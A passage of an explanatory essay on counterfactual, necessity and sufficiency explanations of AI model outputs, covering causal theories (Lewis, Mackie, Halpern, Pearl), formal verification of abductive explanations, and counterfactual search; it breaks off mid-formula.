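# Was the output necessary? Counterfactual and necessity explanations of AI behaviour

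## What it means to say that an output had to happen

A counterfactual explanation of an AI system's output states what the output would have been for the same case had something been different. For example, a bank's model would have approved a loan applicant if her income had been higher. A necessity explanation makes a stronger-sounding claim, either that the output could not have been different or that it could not have occurred without some particular feature or instruction. Both kinds of explanation draw on an older literature on causation in philosophy, law and statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes David Lewis's 1973 theory as the best known.

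The system is usually a learned model, which is a mathematical function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers, in a large language model) until the outputs fit the training data. The weights then stay fixed, so the same function runs on each new input. In a simple neural network, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds an offset, replaces negative results with zero and passes the results on. The last layer might produce a risk score or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling program then usually draws a token at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text.

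Anyone who has the weights can print every number in this process, but the numbers are not organised into reasons. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) call many such models opaque because people cannot understand the reasoning behind particular predictions.

### Two claims in one phrase

Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant with an income under 20,000 and every applicant with a recent default. Maria has both, and the model refuses her. Did the refusal have to happen?

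In one sense, Maria's refusal had to happen, because given her income, no change to the rest of her file would have produced an approval. Her low income was therefore sufficient for the refusal, but it was not necessary, since the model would still have refused her with a higher income and the same default. People easily move from the true claim that the refusal was unavoidable given her income to the false claim that she was refused because of her income and would otherwise have got the loan. If Maria made this mistake, she might spend a year earning more in the belief that it would get her the loan.

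Confusing necessity with sufficiency is partly excusable because, in logic, "x is necessary for y" and "y is sufficient for x" are the same statement. Watson and colleagues point out that this equivalence does not hold for causes. For example, oxygen is a necessary cause of a fire, but the fire is not a sufficient cause of the oxygen.

Every output is also unavoidable in the sense that, once the weights, the input and the random draws used in sampling are fixed, the model can produce only one output. (Rounding can differ slightly between runs on real hardware, so it must be fixed too.) This is true of both correct and mistaken outputs, so it cannot explain why a model produced one output rather than another.

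Saying that an output was unavoidable is informative only if the speaker specifies the range of variation, which is the set of altered inputs, internal states or random draws that the claim covers. An output is unavoidable if it stays the same under every change in that range. The refusal of Maria's loan application is unavoidable across all files that share her income, but avoidable across all possible files, since an applicant with a good income and no default might get the loan.

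A claim that X was necessary for an output must also specify what replaces X and what else is held fixed. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) makes part of this explicit by working with regions of inputs. A region is a necessary but insufficient cause of an output if no input outside it gives that output and some inputs inside it also fail to. A region is a sufficient but unnecessary cause if every input inside it gives the output and some inputs outside it do too. These definitions describe what happens when someone sets the inputs of a fixed, trained model, not how incomes or defaults come about in the world.

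### A model with three features

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with three features, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. The output is "yes" when 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5, and "no" otherwise. For the input (1,1,1), the total is 0.6, so the output is "yes".

We can test each feature by changing it alone. Setting a to 0 brings the total down to 0.2, and the output becomes no. Setting b to 0 brings it to 0.5, which is still a yes, and the same goes for c. Feature a is therefore a necessary condition of this output, while b and c are not. Lawyers would call a a "but-for" condition, because the output would have been different but for a, with everything else held fixed.

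Feature a is not sufficient, though. With a at 1 and b and c at 0, the total is 0.4 and the output is no, so the yes also depended on at least one of b and c being present. Someone who tested only one feature at a time would miss this and report that b and c made no difference, because removing either one alone leaves the output at yes. No single feature is sufficient, but a with b is, and so is a with c.

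These verdicts depend on the input. On (1,1,0) the total is exactly 0.5, so b is now a but-for condition. But b is still not necessary for a yes across all eight possible inputs, because (1,0,1) gives a yes without it. So "b was necessary" can be true of one case and false of the model as a whole. In this model, a happens to be necessary in both senses. In the terms of *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, the region where a is 1 is a necessary but insufficient cause of yes.

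Whether a feature is a but-for condition also depends on the values it can take. If b could take the value −1 as well as 0 and 1, setting it to −1 on the original input would give 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the output would be no. Feature b would then become a but-for condition, even though the model's weights had not changed.

### Two causes at once

The problem with b and c is called overdetermination, which occurs when two or more causes are present and each alone would have produced the output. Here, either b or c would have been enough given a. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the standard example of a dry forest in which lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a lit match. If either is enough to burn down the forest, removing only one of them would not prevent the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the but-for test,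 even though both are causes.

The test fails in a different way in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and prevents a second cause from producing it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's rock, which was also on target, hits nothing. The bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown, yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not. An AI service can easily have this structure. Suppose a filter blocks a request and returns a refusal before the request reaches the language model, which would also have refused it. Removing the filter would change nothing the user sees, even though the filter produced the refusal.

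The philosopher J. L. Mackie responded to the first problem in the 1960s. An investigator who blames a house fire on a short circuit can accept that the fire also needed flammable material nearby, and that the house could have burned in some other way. The short circuit was an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that was itself unnecessary but sufficient for the fire, and the initials give the name INUS condition. The University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004) summarises Mackie as holding that a cause is at least an INUS condition of its effect.

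Feature b fits the description. It contributes only 0.1, which is insufficient by itself. Together, a and b are sufficient, and b is necessary to the pair because a alone is not enough. The pair itself is unnecessary, because a and c would also have been sufficient. Mackie's approach picks out b because it considers a and b without c, whereas the but-for test keeps c at 1, so removing b doesn't change the output. Preemption is harder for Mackie's idea to handle alone. An accurate throw at a bottle is part of a set of conditions that would normally be enough to break it, and this is true of Billy's throw as well as Suzy's.

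Halpern's definition of an actual cause deals with both problems by freezing facts. It applies to a particular case and has three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some change to the candidate cause that would have removed the outcome, possibly with certain other facts frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the second condition.

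To apply this to the bottle, Halpern adds two facts to the story, whether Suzy's rock hits and whether Billy's does. Billy's rock hits only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. In the actual case, Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and holding other facts fixed doesn't change that. The same test identifies the filter as a cause of the refusal. If we hold fixed that the language model produced no refusal and remove the filter, the user no longer gets one.

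In the forest fire example, neither the lightning nor the match meets the conditions alone, but the two together do, so each is part of a cause. Similarly, on the input (1,1,1), features b and c are a cause only together, while a is a cause by itself.

An earlier, looser version of the definition, which Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, also allowed the analyst to set other facts to values they never had, subject to some restrictions. Under that version, b is a cause in its own right, because b determines the output once c is set to 0. Mothilal and colleagues follow this version when they count all three features as actual causes. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) argues for the looser rule on the grounds that some genuine causes show up only under conditions that differ from the actual ones.

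However, the looser rule gives some odd results. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the intended victim drinks it and lives. The looser rule counts the antidote as a cause of the survival because it would have mattered if the coffee had been poisoned. A safety instruction in a prompt that nobody tried to misuse is in the same position. Halpern's stricter rule does not count the antidote as a cause by itself, but does count it as part of one, together with the assassin's restraint.

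According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), such definitions share the idea that one event causes another if it passes the but-for test once some suitable further fact is taken as given. Most of the disagreement, which is far from resolved, is about which facts are suitable. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's first account. They mostly take an example where an existing definition gives a counterintuitive answer and build a new definition that avoids it. Beckers doubts that this method can ever produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions. Beckers instead starts from the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set, which is close to Mackie's, and works out twelve ways of making it precise. One of the twelve is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, but Beckers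 prefers another.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to how the range of variation affects what counts as a cause under Halpern's definition. In the paper's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, a half dose or a full dose, her act is a cause of Bob's death and Jane's is not part of one. If Julie's only options were a half dose or a full dose, Bob would have survived only if Jane had given nothing and Julie had given half. Both acts would have to change, so both are part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn considers this a defect and asks why Jane's responsibility should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

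That complaint seems fair when the claim is about people. It is less worrying for a claim about a model's output, provided that whoever makes the claim lists the permitted values. The same thing happens with feature b, where allowing the value −1 and ruling it out give two answers because they pose two different questions. Without the list, a reader cannot tell which question the answer belongs to.

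What counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. In the forest fire example, Halpern shows that adding variables for how the fire started (by match alone, by lightning alone, by both) makes the lightning and the match each a cause rather than part of one. Similarly, the same output of a neural network may have different actual causes depending on whether the variables are its input features, its layers or its individual units.

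Researchers can now compute such causes for small networks. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) considers networks whose input features influence one another. For example, high expenses without a high income push an applicant's cash flow below zero. The researchers' program searches for every minimal set of features that meets Halpern's conditions. In their experiments, 68.7% of cases had more than one such set, so an explanation that named only one cause would usually have left out others.

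In Strobel and colleagues' case study on the US food-assistance programme SNAP, ignoring the links between features more than doubled the median number of reported causes. Of these reported causes, 14.9% were spurious according to the diagram of links that the researchers supplied, which the method takes as given. The features are all yes-or-no, and the largest problems that their software could mostly finish within three minutes had about thirty features, which makes them much smaller than a language model's prompt.

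### Three levels of causal question

The three-feature model is simple enough that anyone can work out what it would have done. We have more limited evidence about most systems, and the questions we can answer depend on the kind of evidence we have. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts these questions into three levels.

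Association is the lowest level, which Pearl writes as P(y|x), the probability of y given that we see x. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention is the next level, written P(y|do(x)), the probability of y if we make x happen. A shop cannot predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles its prices, since customers may react in ways the records do not contain. Counterfactuals are the highest level, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that y would have occurred had x been the case, given that in fact neither was. An example is "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Answers at a higher level also settle the corresponding questions at lower levels, but the reverse is generally not true.

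*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to a language model that refuses some requests. At the first level, a researcher finds that certain activations (numbers computed inside the network as it processes an input) predict refusal. At the second, the researcher finds that overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses. At the third, the researcher takes one prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request and asks what change to the activations would have made it refuse. The claim "this was necessary for the output" belongs to the third level, because it concerns what would have happened in a particular case.

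Published claims are sometimes stronger than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims about the insides of models, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method behind them allowed. They assigned levels by mapping common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the three rungs, and they attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings. The figure is best taken as a measure of how easily readers could be misled.

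Pearl separates the third level from the second because nobody can take a patient who received a drug and rerun the same patient without it. The third level is easier to reach with a trained network, because someone can change one feature of the input and run the network again with the same weights. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that a fully specified causal model is enough for reasoning about counterfactuals. A network with known weights and fixed random draws comes close to being such a model for questions about its inputs.

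Rerunning the network still leaves several difficulties. It shows how the network's output would change, but the questioner may care about the world upstream of the network, where a different income would have come with a different job. The random draws used for the original output may also be lost. Joshi and colleagues insist that when the change is to an activation, someone still has to specify what else stays fixed, which is much less obvious inside a network than in a table of applicants.

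### Degrees of necessity

A but-for claim about one fully specified case is simply true or false. Over many cases, or where part of the case is unknown, it makes sense to ask how likely it is to be true. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the standard definitions for a condition x and an outcome y, writing x′ and y′ for their absence. The subscript marks what someone sets by intervention. The probability of necessity is

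$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$

or the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the condition, given that both in fact occurred. The probability of sufficiency is

$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$

or the chance that the condition would have produced the outcome, given that in fact neither occurred. The two look at different cases. PN looks back at cases with the outcome and takes the condition away, while PS takes cases without either and adds the condition.

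Watson and colleagues define the terms in another way. For them, the necessity of a factor is the share of cases with the outcome in which the factor is present, and its sufficiency is the share of cases with the factor in which the outcome occurs. Their thought is that a factor is necessary to the extent that few routes to the outcome avoid it. For the three-feature model, with all eight inputs equally likely, the two pairs of definitions give these values for a yes:

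| Feature | PN | PS | Share of yes cases with the feature | Share of cases with the feature that give yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| b (and likewise c) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The PN for b is 1/2 because two inputs with b present give a yes, and removing b flips the answer for (1,1,0) but not for (1,1,1). The definitions agree about a but not about b, so reporting only that "b has a necessity of two thirds" could mislead a reader who has the other definition in mind.

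The two measures can disagree much more than this. If we add a fourth feature that the model ignores but that always equals a in the available data, every yes case has it, so its necessity is 1 on the share-based measure. Its PN is 0, because changing it doesn't change the output. Watson and colleagues can avoid this result by drawing their cases from interventions, which their framework permits, but the causal information then comes from the set of cases.

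Pearl's version also depends on the range. Suppose that b and c always match in the applicants the model sees. Then the only yes case is (1,1,1), and the PN of b falls from 1/2 to 0 if removing b leaves c unchanged, but rises to 1 if b causes c, so that removing b also removes c. Data on how often b and c occur together cannot distinguish these two situations. Tian and Pearl prove more generally that frequencies alone need not determine the probability of necessity.

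### Unavoidable and wrong

None of this shows whether an output was good. A model that refuses every loan application makes refusal unavoidable over any range of inputs, but it is wrong about every applicant who would have repaid. In the three-feature model, suppose that feature a records whether the applicant lives in a favoured postcode. "You were approved because of your postcode, and would otherwise have been refused" is then a true and precise explanation, and a reason to stop using the model. A correct output can also be avoidable, since a language model may give the right answer on one random draw and a wrong one on the next.

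The confusion is easy to fall into because "it had to" also works as an excuse. When a bank employee tells Maria that the system had no choice, the claim covers possible changes to her file but holds fixed the model's weights, the rule about defaults and the decision to let a model handle loan applications. People made those choices, and different ones might well have led to an approval.

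## Proving that an output cannot change within a stated range of inputs

Anyone who knows the bank's two rules can confirm that every file with Maria's income would be refused. A neural network has no such list of rules to check. An auditor could try ten thousand altered files and get a refusal every time, and the next one might still be approved. Ruling that out takes a proof that covers every input in the range. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Given a network and a range of inputs, it proves that the output is the same throughout the range, finds a counterexample (an input in the range that gives a different output), or stops without an answer.

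Such a proof becomes an explanation when we ask how much of the input must stay the same to guarantee the output.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Let f be the model, x the input and R the range of variation. For a set of features S, write $z_S = x_S$ when another input z has the same values as x on every feature in S, and write $\bar{S}$ for the features outside S. Then S is a sufficient set if

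$\forall z \in R:\; z_S = x_S \Rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$

or in words, if every input in the range that matches x on S gives the same output as x. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with nothing to spare, meaning that it stops being sufficient if it loses any one feature.

A set S is contrastive if changing only the features in S can change the output:

$\exists z \in R:\; z_{\bar{S}} = x_{\bar{S}} \text{ and } f(z) \neq f(x)$

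A contrastive explanation is a contrastive set that stops being contrastive if any member is removed. Such a set may still have more members than another one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fixing features 2 and 3 together guarantees the output and fixing either alone does not, but fixing feature 1 alone is also enough.

In the three-feature model, the input (1,1,1) has two abductive explanations, {a,b} and {a,c}. It also has two contrastive explanations, {a} and {b,c}, because changing a alone, or b and c together, turns the yes into a no.

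Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. If the contrastive explanations are {a} and {b,c}, a hitting set must contain a and either b or c, so the abductive explanations are {a,b} and {a,c}. In the other direction, the minimal sets that hit both {a,b} and {a,c} are {a} and {b,c}. Fixing a set of features guarantees the output only if the features left free cannot change it, so the fixed features must include at least one member of every contrastive set.

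The duality can reveal missing explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skips" for anything long, "reads" for anything short that starts a new thread, and "reads" for a short follow-up only if the author is known. For a short, new item by a known author, they give "short and new" as the only abductive explanation. But "short and by a known author" is also sufficient, since the tree predicts "reads" for such items whether or not they are new. The contrastive explanations are the length alone, and the thread and author together, so by the paper's duality theorem there must be two abductive explanations. The omission does not affect the theorem, but if specialists can miss an alternative among four features, a reader who sees one explanation should not assume that it is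 the only one.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a feature necessary for an output if it belongs to every sufficient set. They prove that a feature meets this definition exactly when changing it alone can change the output, which is the but-for test applied over the range. Feature a passes this test, but feature b does not. Feature b is needed only to make the set {a,b} sufficient, which makes it one of Mackie's INUS conditions, but someone given {a,b} as an explanation of the yes might well conclude that b was necessary for that output.

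### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is to free features one by one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, set the procedure out in a form that works with any suitable verifier:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value. This set is sufficient, since nothing can change.
2. Free the next feature, so that it can vary within the range together with all the features already free.
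3. Run the verifier. If it proves that the output stays the same, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

On the input (1,1,1), freeing a allows a counterexample, so a stays in the explanation. Freeing b can lower the total only to 0.5, which allows no counterexample, so b is removed. Freeing c as well as b allows (1,0,0), for which the output is no, so c stays and the explanation is {a,c}. Testing c before b would have given {a,b}. One pass is enough because later steps only free more features, so any counterexample found earlier is still possible at the end.

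Testing every feature alone and then freeing all those that pass can break the guarantee, although it would be faster. Both b and c pass on their own, for example, but they cannot both be freed. Boumazouza and colleagues' method avoids this problem by calculating an upper limit on how much each feature could help a rival output, and freeing a whole group only if the limits add up to less than the original output's lead.

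The order in which the algorithm takes the features can greatly affect which explanation it finds. Suppose a model outputs yes when at least ten of twenty features are present, and all twenty are. Any ten features form an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 explanations. Each feature appears in half of them, but no feature is necessary, since removing any one leaves nineteen. Bassan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of explanations grows exponentially with the number of features.

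The effect also appears in real networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) used several orderings to explain the same traffic sign classifications by the same small network, over the same range. Explanations averaged 737 pixels with one ordering and 352 with another. Both sets come with the same guarantee, which means that many pixels in the larger explanations were included only because of the order.

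### How a verifier reaches a proof

A verifier cannot try every value of a continuous feature, so it calculates bounds on the outputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) works through a toy network whose inputs are 0, 1 and 1 and whose outputs are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To test whether fixing the second and third inputs is enough to guarantee class 2, they let the first vary between 0 and 1. One unit in the middle layer adds twice the first input, twice the second and the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Similar arithmetic for the remaining units puts the class 1 output between 15 and 22 and the class 2 output between 46 and 55. These intervals do not overlap, so the network predicts class 2 for every value of the first input between 0 and 1.

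If the intervals had overlapped, the check would have been inconclusive, because such bounds are often looser than the true range of outputs. The verifier then commonly picks a unit that replaces negative values with zero and considers separately the cases where its input is negative and where it is not. The bounds are tighter in each case, and the verifier can split again if they are still too loose. However, each split can double the number of cases, so at worst the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Practical verifiers therefore stop after a time limit.

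### Where the timeouts go

When the verifier runs out of time on a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva fix that feature again, as though the verifier had found a counterexample. The result is still provably sufficient, but it may contain features that it doesn't need.

De Palma and colleagues show the effect of verifier timeouts in a small network trained on breast cancer data. Each of its nine input features may change by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that features 1 to 5 can vary together without changing the output. It finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on feature 7, so both stay fixed. It then proves that feature 8 can vary too, and times out on feature 9. The explanation is the set of fixed features, {6,7,9}. It does not show that feature 6 is included because of a counterexample and features 7 and 9 only because the verifier timed out.

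Their method, FaVeX, instead sorts features into three groups. Invariant features are those the verifier has proved can vary together, counterfactual features are those for which it found a counterexample, and the rest are unknown. Unknown features stay free in later tests, which is the important change. In the example, feature 7 goes into the unknown group, and with it free to vary, the verifier finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The explanation grows to {6,7,8,9}, but readers can now see that only feature 7 is undecided.

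A counterfactual feature belongs to at least one combination of changes that alters the output, but several other features may have to change at the same time. In the first run, the verifier proved that feature 8 could vary along with features 1 to 5 without changing the output. Changing feature 8 alone therefore cannot change the output, so it is not a but-for condition. It makes a difference only in combination with feature 7. De Palma and colleagues describe the counterfactual features as clearly decisive for the outcome, which is too strong if "decisive" means necessary.

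### What the proofs cost

De Palma and colleagues tested FaVeX mainly on image classifiers. The table gives their averages for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and each pixel's brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

| Activations in the network | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Of these, unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
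| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | not separated | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | not separated | 48 seconds |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |

On the two small networks, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than the best earlier search strategy running on the same verifier. It starts by testing large groups of pixels together and switches to single pixels once groups stop passing. It also looks for each new counterexample close to the previous input that almost changed the output, which accounts for much of the speedup.

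According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier exact methods could find explanations from which provably no feature could be removed for networks with 20 to 60 activations. Huang and Marques-Silva reached 300 activations in 2023 on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, but these had only five input features. The increase to 230,000 activations is large, but the results are not equivalent. More than half of the pixels in the largest network's explanations are unknown, meaning nobody has shown that the explanations need them. The averages for that network also come from only three images. Earlier work had trained the network to resist small changes to its input, which makes proofs easier than for an ordinary network of the same size.

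Under the older definition, which fixes a pixel after a timeout, the same verifier took about four hours per digit on the largest network and seven hours per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It found no counterexamples in either case. FaVeX found 207 counterfactual pixels per digit and 467 per photograph because it let the unknown pixels vary too so, as with feature 8, the 207 pixels can't be counted as 207 but-for conditions.

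Bassan and colleagues also reduce the computation needed by running most of the proofs on a smaller network. Their 2025 method merges units that behave similarly over the range and replaces each exact output with an interval wide enough to cover the error this introduces. If a set of features is sufficient for the small network, it is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the method runs the counterexample through the original network. If the counterexample holds there too, the feature being tested stays in the explanation. If not, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again.

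This method of abstraction and refinement cut computing time by 41% for MNIST, 36% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for traffic signs. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm on the full network. Given enough time, both methods arrive at the same explanation.

The same experiments compared the proof-based method with Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling altered inputs. Anchors took about half a second per digit, and the verifier confirmed that its sets were sufficient in 25% of cases, compared with 22% for SIS. On CIFAR-10, the rates fell to 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS. The proof-based method was always right by construction, but it took two minutes per digit and almost three hours per traffic sign. This is a harsh test for the sampling methods, because they aim only for sets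 that are nearly sufficient, and a single rare counterexample counts as a failure. Still, the results show that a set from Anchors or SIS should not serve as evidence that an output was unavoidable.

### Necessary for one input or for all of them

Part of this computational difficulty is inherent in the problem, and it depends on which claim someone wants to prove. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) analyse the difficulty for networks whose features are all 0 or 1. Checking whether a feature was necessary for one output is easy, because it only requires running the network with the original feature and again with it flipped. Checking whether a feature is necessary for every possible input is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for one output is also coNP-complete, because that claim covers all the values the other features might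 take.

It is far easier to prove that a feature was necessary for an output in a given case than to prove that a set of features made the output unavoidable. Proving necessity doesn't require a verifier when each feature has only one alternative value. When a feature can take a continuous range of values, finding one that changes the output is enough to prove the feature necessary, but if a search finds none, a verifier is still needed to prove that none exists.

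Under their definition, a feature is necessary for all inputs only if flipping it changes the output on every input. In the three-feature model, a is necessary for every yes, but it fails this stricter test because on (0,0,0) the output is no and stays no when a becomes 1.

A set of features can also be sufficient for every input, meaning that those features always determine the output. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such set from which no feature can be removed, and that it contains every feature that is necessary for at least one input. In the three-feature model, this set contains all three features, because b is necessary on (1,1,0) and c on (1,0,1). These explanations are reliable but often useless, because most features in a realistic model affect the output for at least one input.

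### Whose range, and which inputs

A proof covers only the stated range of inputs, and changing that range can change the explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva give a model with three numerical features that outputs 1 when x₁ is strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The input (1,1,1) gives 1. If the features can take any value, the only abductive explanation contains all three, because a large enough x₂ or x₃ changes the output. If the changes to the features can total at most 1, x₁ alone is sufficient, because with x₁ fixed at 1, 4x₁ is 4 and x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3.

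Widening the range has opposite effects on sufficiency and necessity. A set of features that is sufficient over a wide range is also sufficient over any narrower range inside it, but a wider range may include a counterexample. A feature that is a but-for condition over a narrow range remains one when the range widens, because the change that altered the output is still allowed. Someone who wants to present an output as unavoidable therefore has a reason to choose a narrow range. The proofs in the MNIST experiments cover digits whose free pixels are somewhat lighter or darker, but not the same digit in another person's handwriting. Boumazouza and colleagues note that, for classifiers of large photographs, even networks trained for robustness may have provably safe regions that span only a few pixels.

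Researchers who use these methods reply that any explanation holds only within some range of inputs, and that their explanations at least give the range. I think this is a sound defence of the method, but it does not help a reader who is asking about a change outside the range.

The range may also include inputs that could never occur. Suppose every real applicant with feature a also has b or c. Then a alone is sufficient among real applicants, but a verifier that allows the impossible input (1,0,0) will add b or c to the explanation. A proof that an output is unavoidable still holds if the range includes impossible inputs, because it covers the realistic ones as well. Claims about which features were needed become weaker, however, since a feature may appear in the explanation only to rule out a counterexample that no applicant could submit. Excluding impossible inputs from the range solves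 this problem but requires knowing how the features constrain one another, which is manageable for income and expenses but much harder for the pixels of a photograph.

### Explanations too large to read

An explanation that lists 457 of a digit's 784 pixels is hard to use, however sound the proof. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, trace the problem to the demand for an absolute guarantee, and study a weaker one. A set S meets it if, with S fixed and the other features drawn from a distribution D, the output stays the same with probability at least δ:

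$\Pr_{z \sim D}\left(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right) \geq \delta$

Setting δ to 0.95 allows smaller sets, because a set can now qualify despite rare counterexamples. But fixing more features can now lower the probability of getting the same output. In the three-feature model, the output for (1,0,1) is yes. If all eight inputs are equally likely, fixing a at 1 gives a yes with probability 3/4, but also fixing b at 0 lowers that probability to 1/2. The deletion algorithm depends on this never happening, so it no longer reliably finds a qualifying set that contains no smaller one. Finding such a set for a single output is NP-hard even when the model is a decision tree.

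Averaging over many inputs removes this difficulty. Bassan and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that adding a feature to a set never lowers the average probability. When the distribution is a fixed dataset, a simple algorithm can therefore find a set in which every feature is needed in polynomial time for any model that runs efficiently, including a neural network. This makes it tractable to check claims such as "two recorded applicants with the same income and default history get the same decision 95% of the time". Finding such a set for one output of a neural network remains NP-hard, even with a fixed dataset. A bank could therefore use the averaged claim to describe its model, but Maria could not use it to learn whether her own refusal was unavoidable.

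Another response is to prove only that the output cannot change to one particular alternative. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign is less dangerous than one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h limit, yet most proof-based explanations treat every wrong answer alike. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that lets the user choose the alternative. ViTaX ranks features by how strongly they push the output towards that alternative. It then searches for the largest number of top-ranked features that can vary together within the stated range without the alternative overtaking the original output.

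The highlighted features therefore mean something different in a ViTaX explanation than in an abductive one. They can change without producing the 60 km/h reading, so interpreting them as necessary for "stop" reverses the meaning of the result. The basic guarantee also covers only the named alternative, so the output could still switch to "no passing".

### The distance to large language models

These proofs do not yet cover large language models. De Palma and colleagues' largest network has about 17 million weights, while even a small language model has billions. Prompts also differ from images, because a pixel can become slightly darker but a word can only be replaced by another word. De Palma and colleagues expect that such discrete data may require substantial changes to the method. A further difficulty is that a language model draws tokens at random and feeds each one back in before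 choosing the next. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, published in October 2026, still describes certifying such models as a fundamental challenge.

 

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes matching versions of the transformer, the architecture behind these models, with simpler machines from formal language theory.

Some proofs about language models cover variation in the random draws instead of the prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prompt fixed and bounds the probability that the model gives an acceptable response. Its program builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a separate check decides whether each finished response is acceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 30%, the true chance of an acceptable response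 must lie between 60% and 70%. This interval is valid whenever the program stops, and it narrows as the tree grows.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran this on models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, testing for leaked private information, insecure code and toxic text. It certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling-based method with the same budget. These proofs show how likely a kind of response is. They rarely show that it is unavoidable, because a language model usually gives some probability to almost any continuation.

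An interval for one prompt also does not show what the model would have done with another. Someone who suspects that an instruction caused a response could run the program on the prompt with and without the instruction. If the two intervals did not overlap, that would prove that removing the instruction changes the probability of such a response, but only for that edit to that prompt.

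## Searching for changed inputs that change the output

Most explanation tools look only for a counterexample and do not attempt a proof. They present the counterexample as the explanation, for example "the model would have approved you with an income of 35,000". This search requires little more than running the model on altered inputs, so it works on systems far too large for a verifier.

### The nearest input with a different output

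Many altered inputs would change a typical output, and most of them explain very little. It doesn't help a refused applicant to hear that the model would have approved a millionaire with no debts. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who had European data protection law partly in mind, proposed looking for the closest such input. For a model f and an input x, the problem is

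$\min_c \; \mathrm{dist}(c, x) \;\text{ subject to }\; f(c) \neq f(x)$

where c is the altered input and dist measures how far it is from x. A classifier's output jumps from one class to another, which makes the constraint awkward to handle directly, so programs usually minimise a sum instead. Mothilal and colleagues write it as

$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathrm{yloss}(f(c), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{dist}(c, x)$

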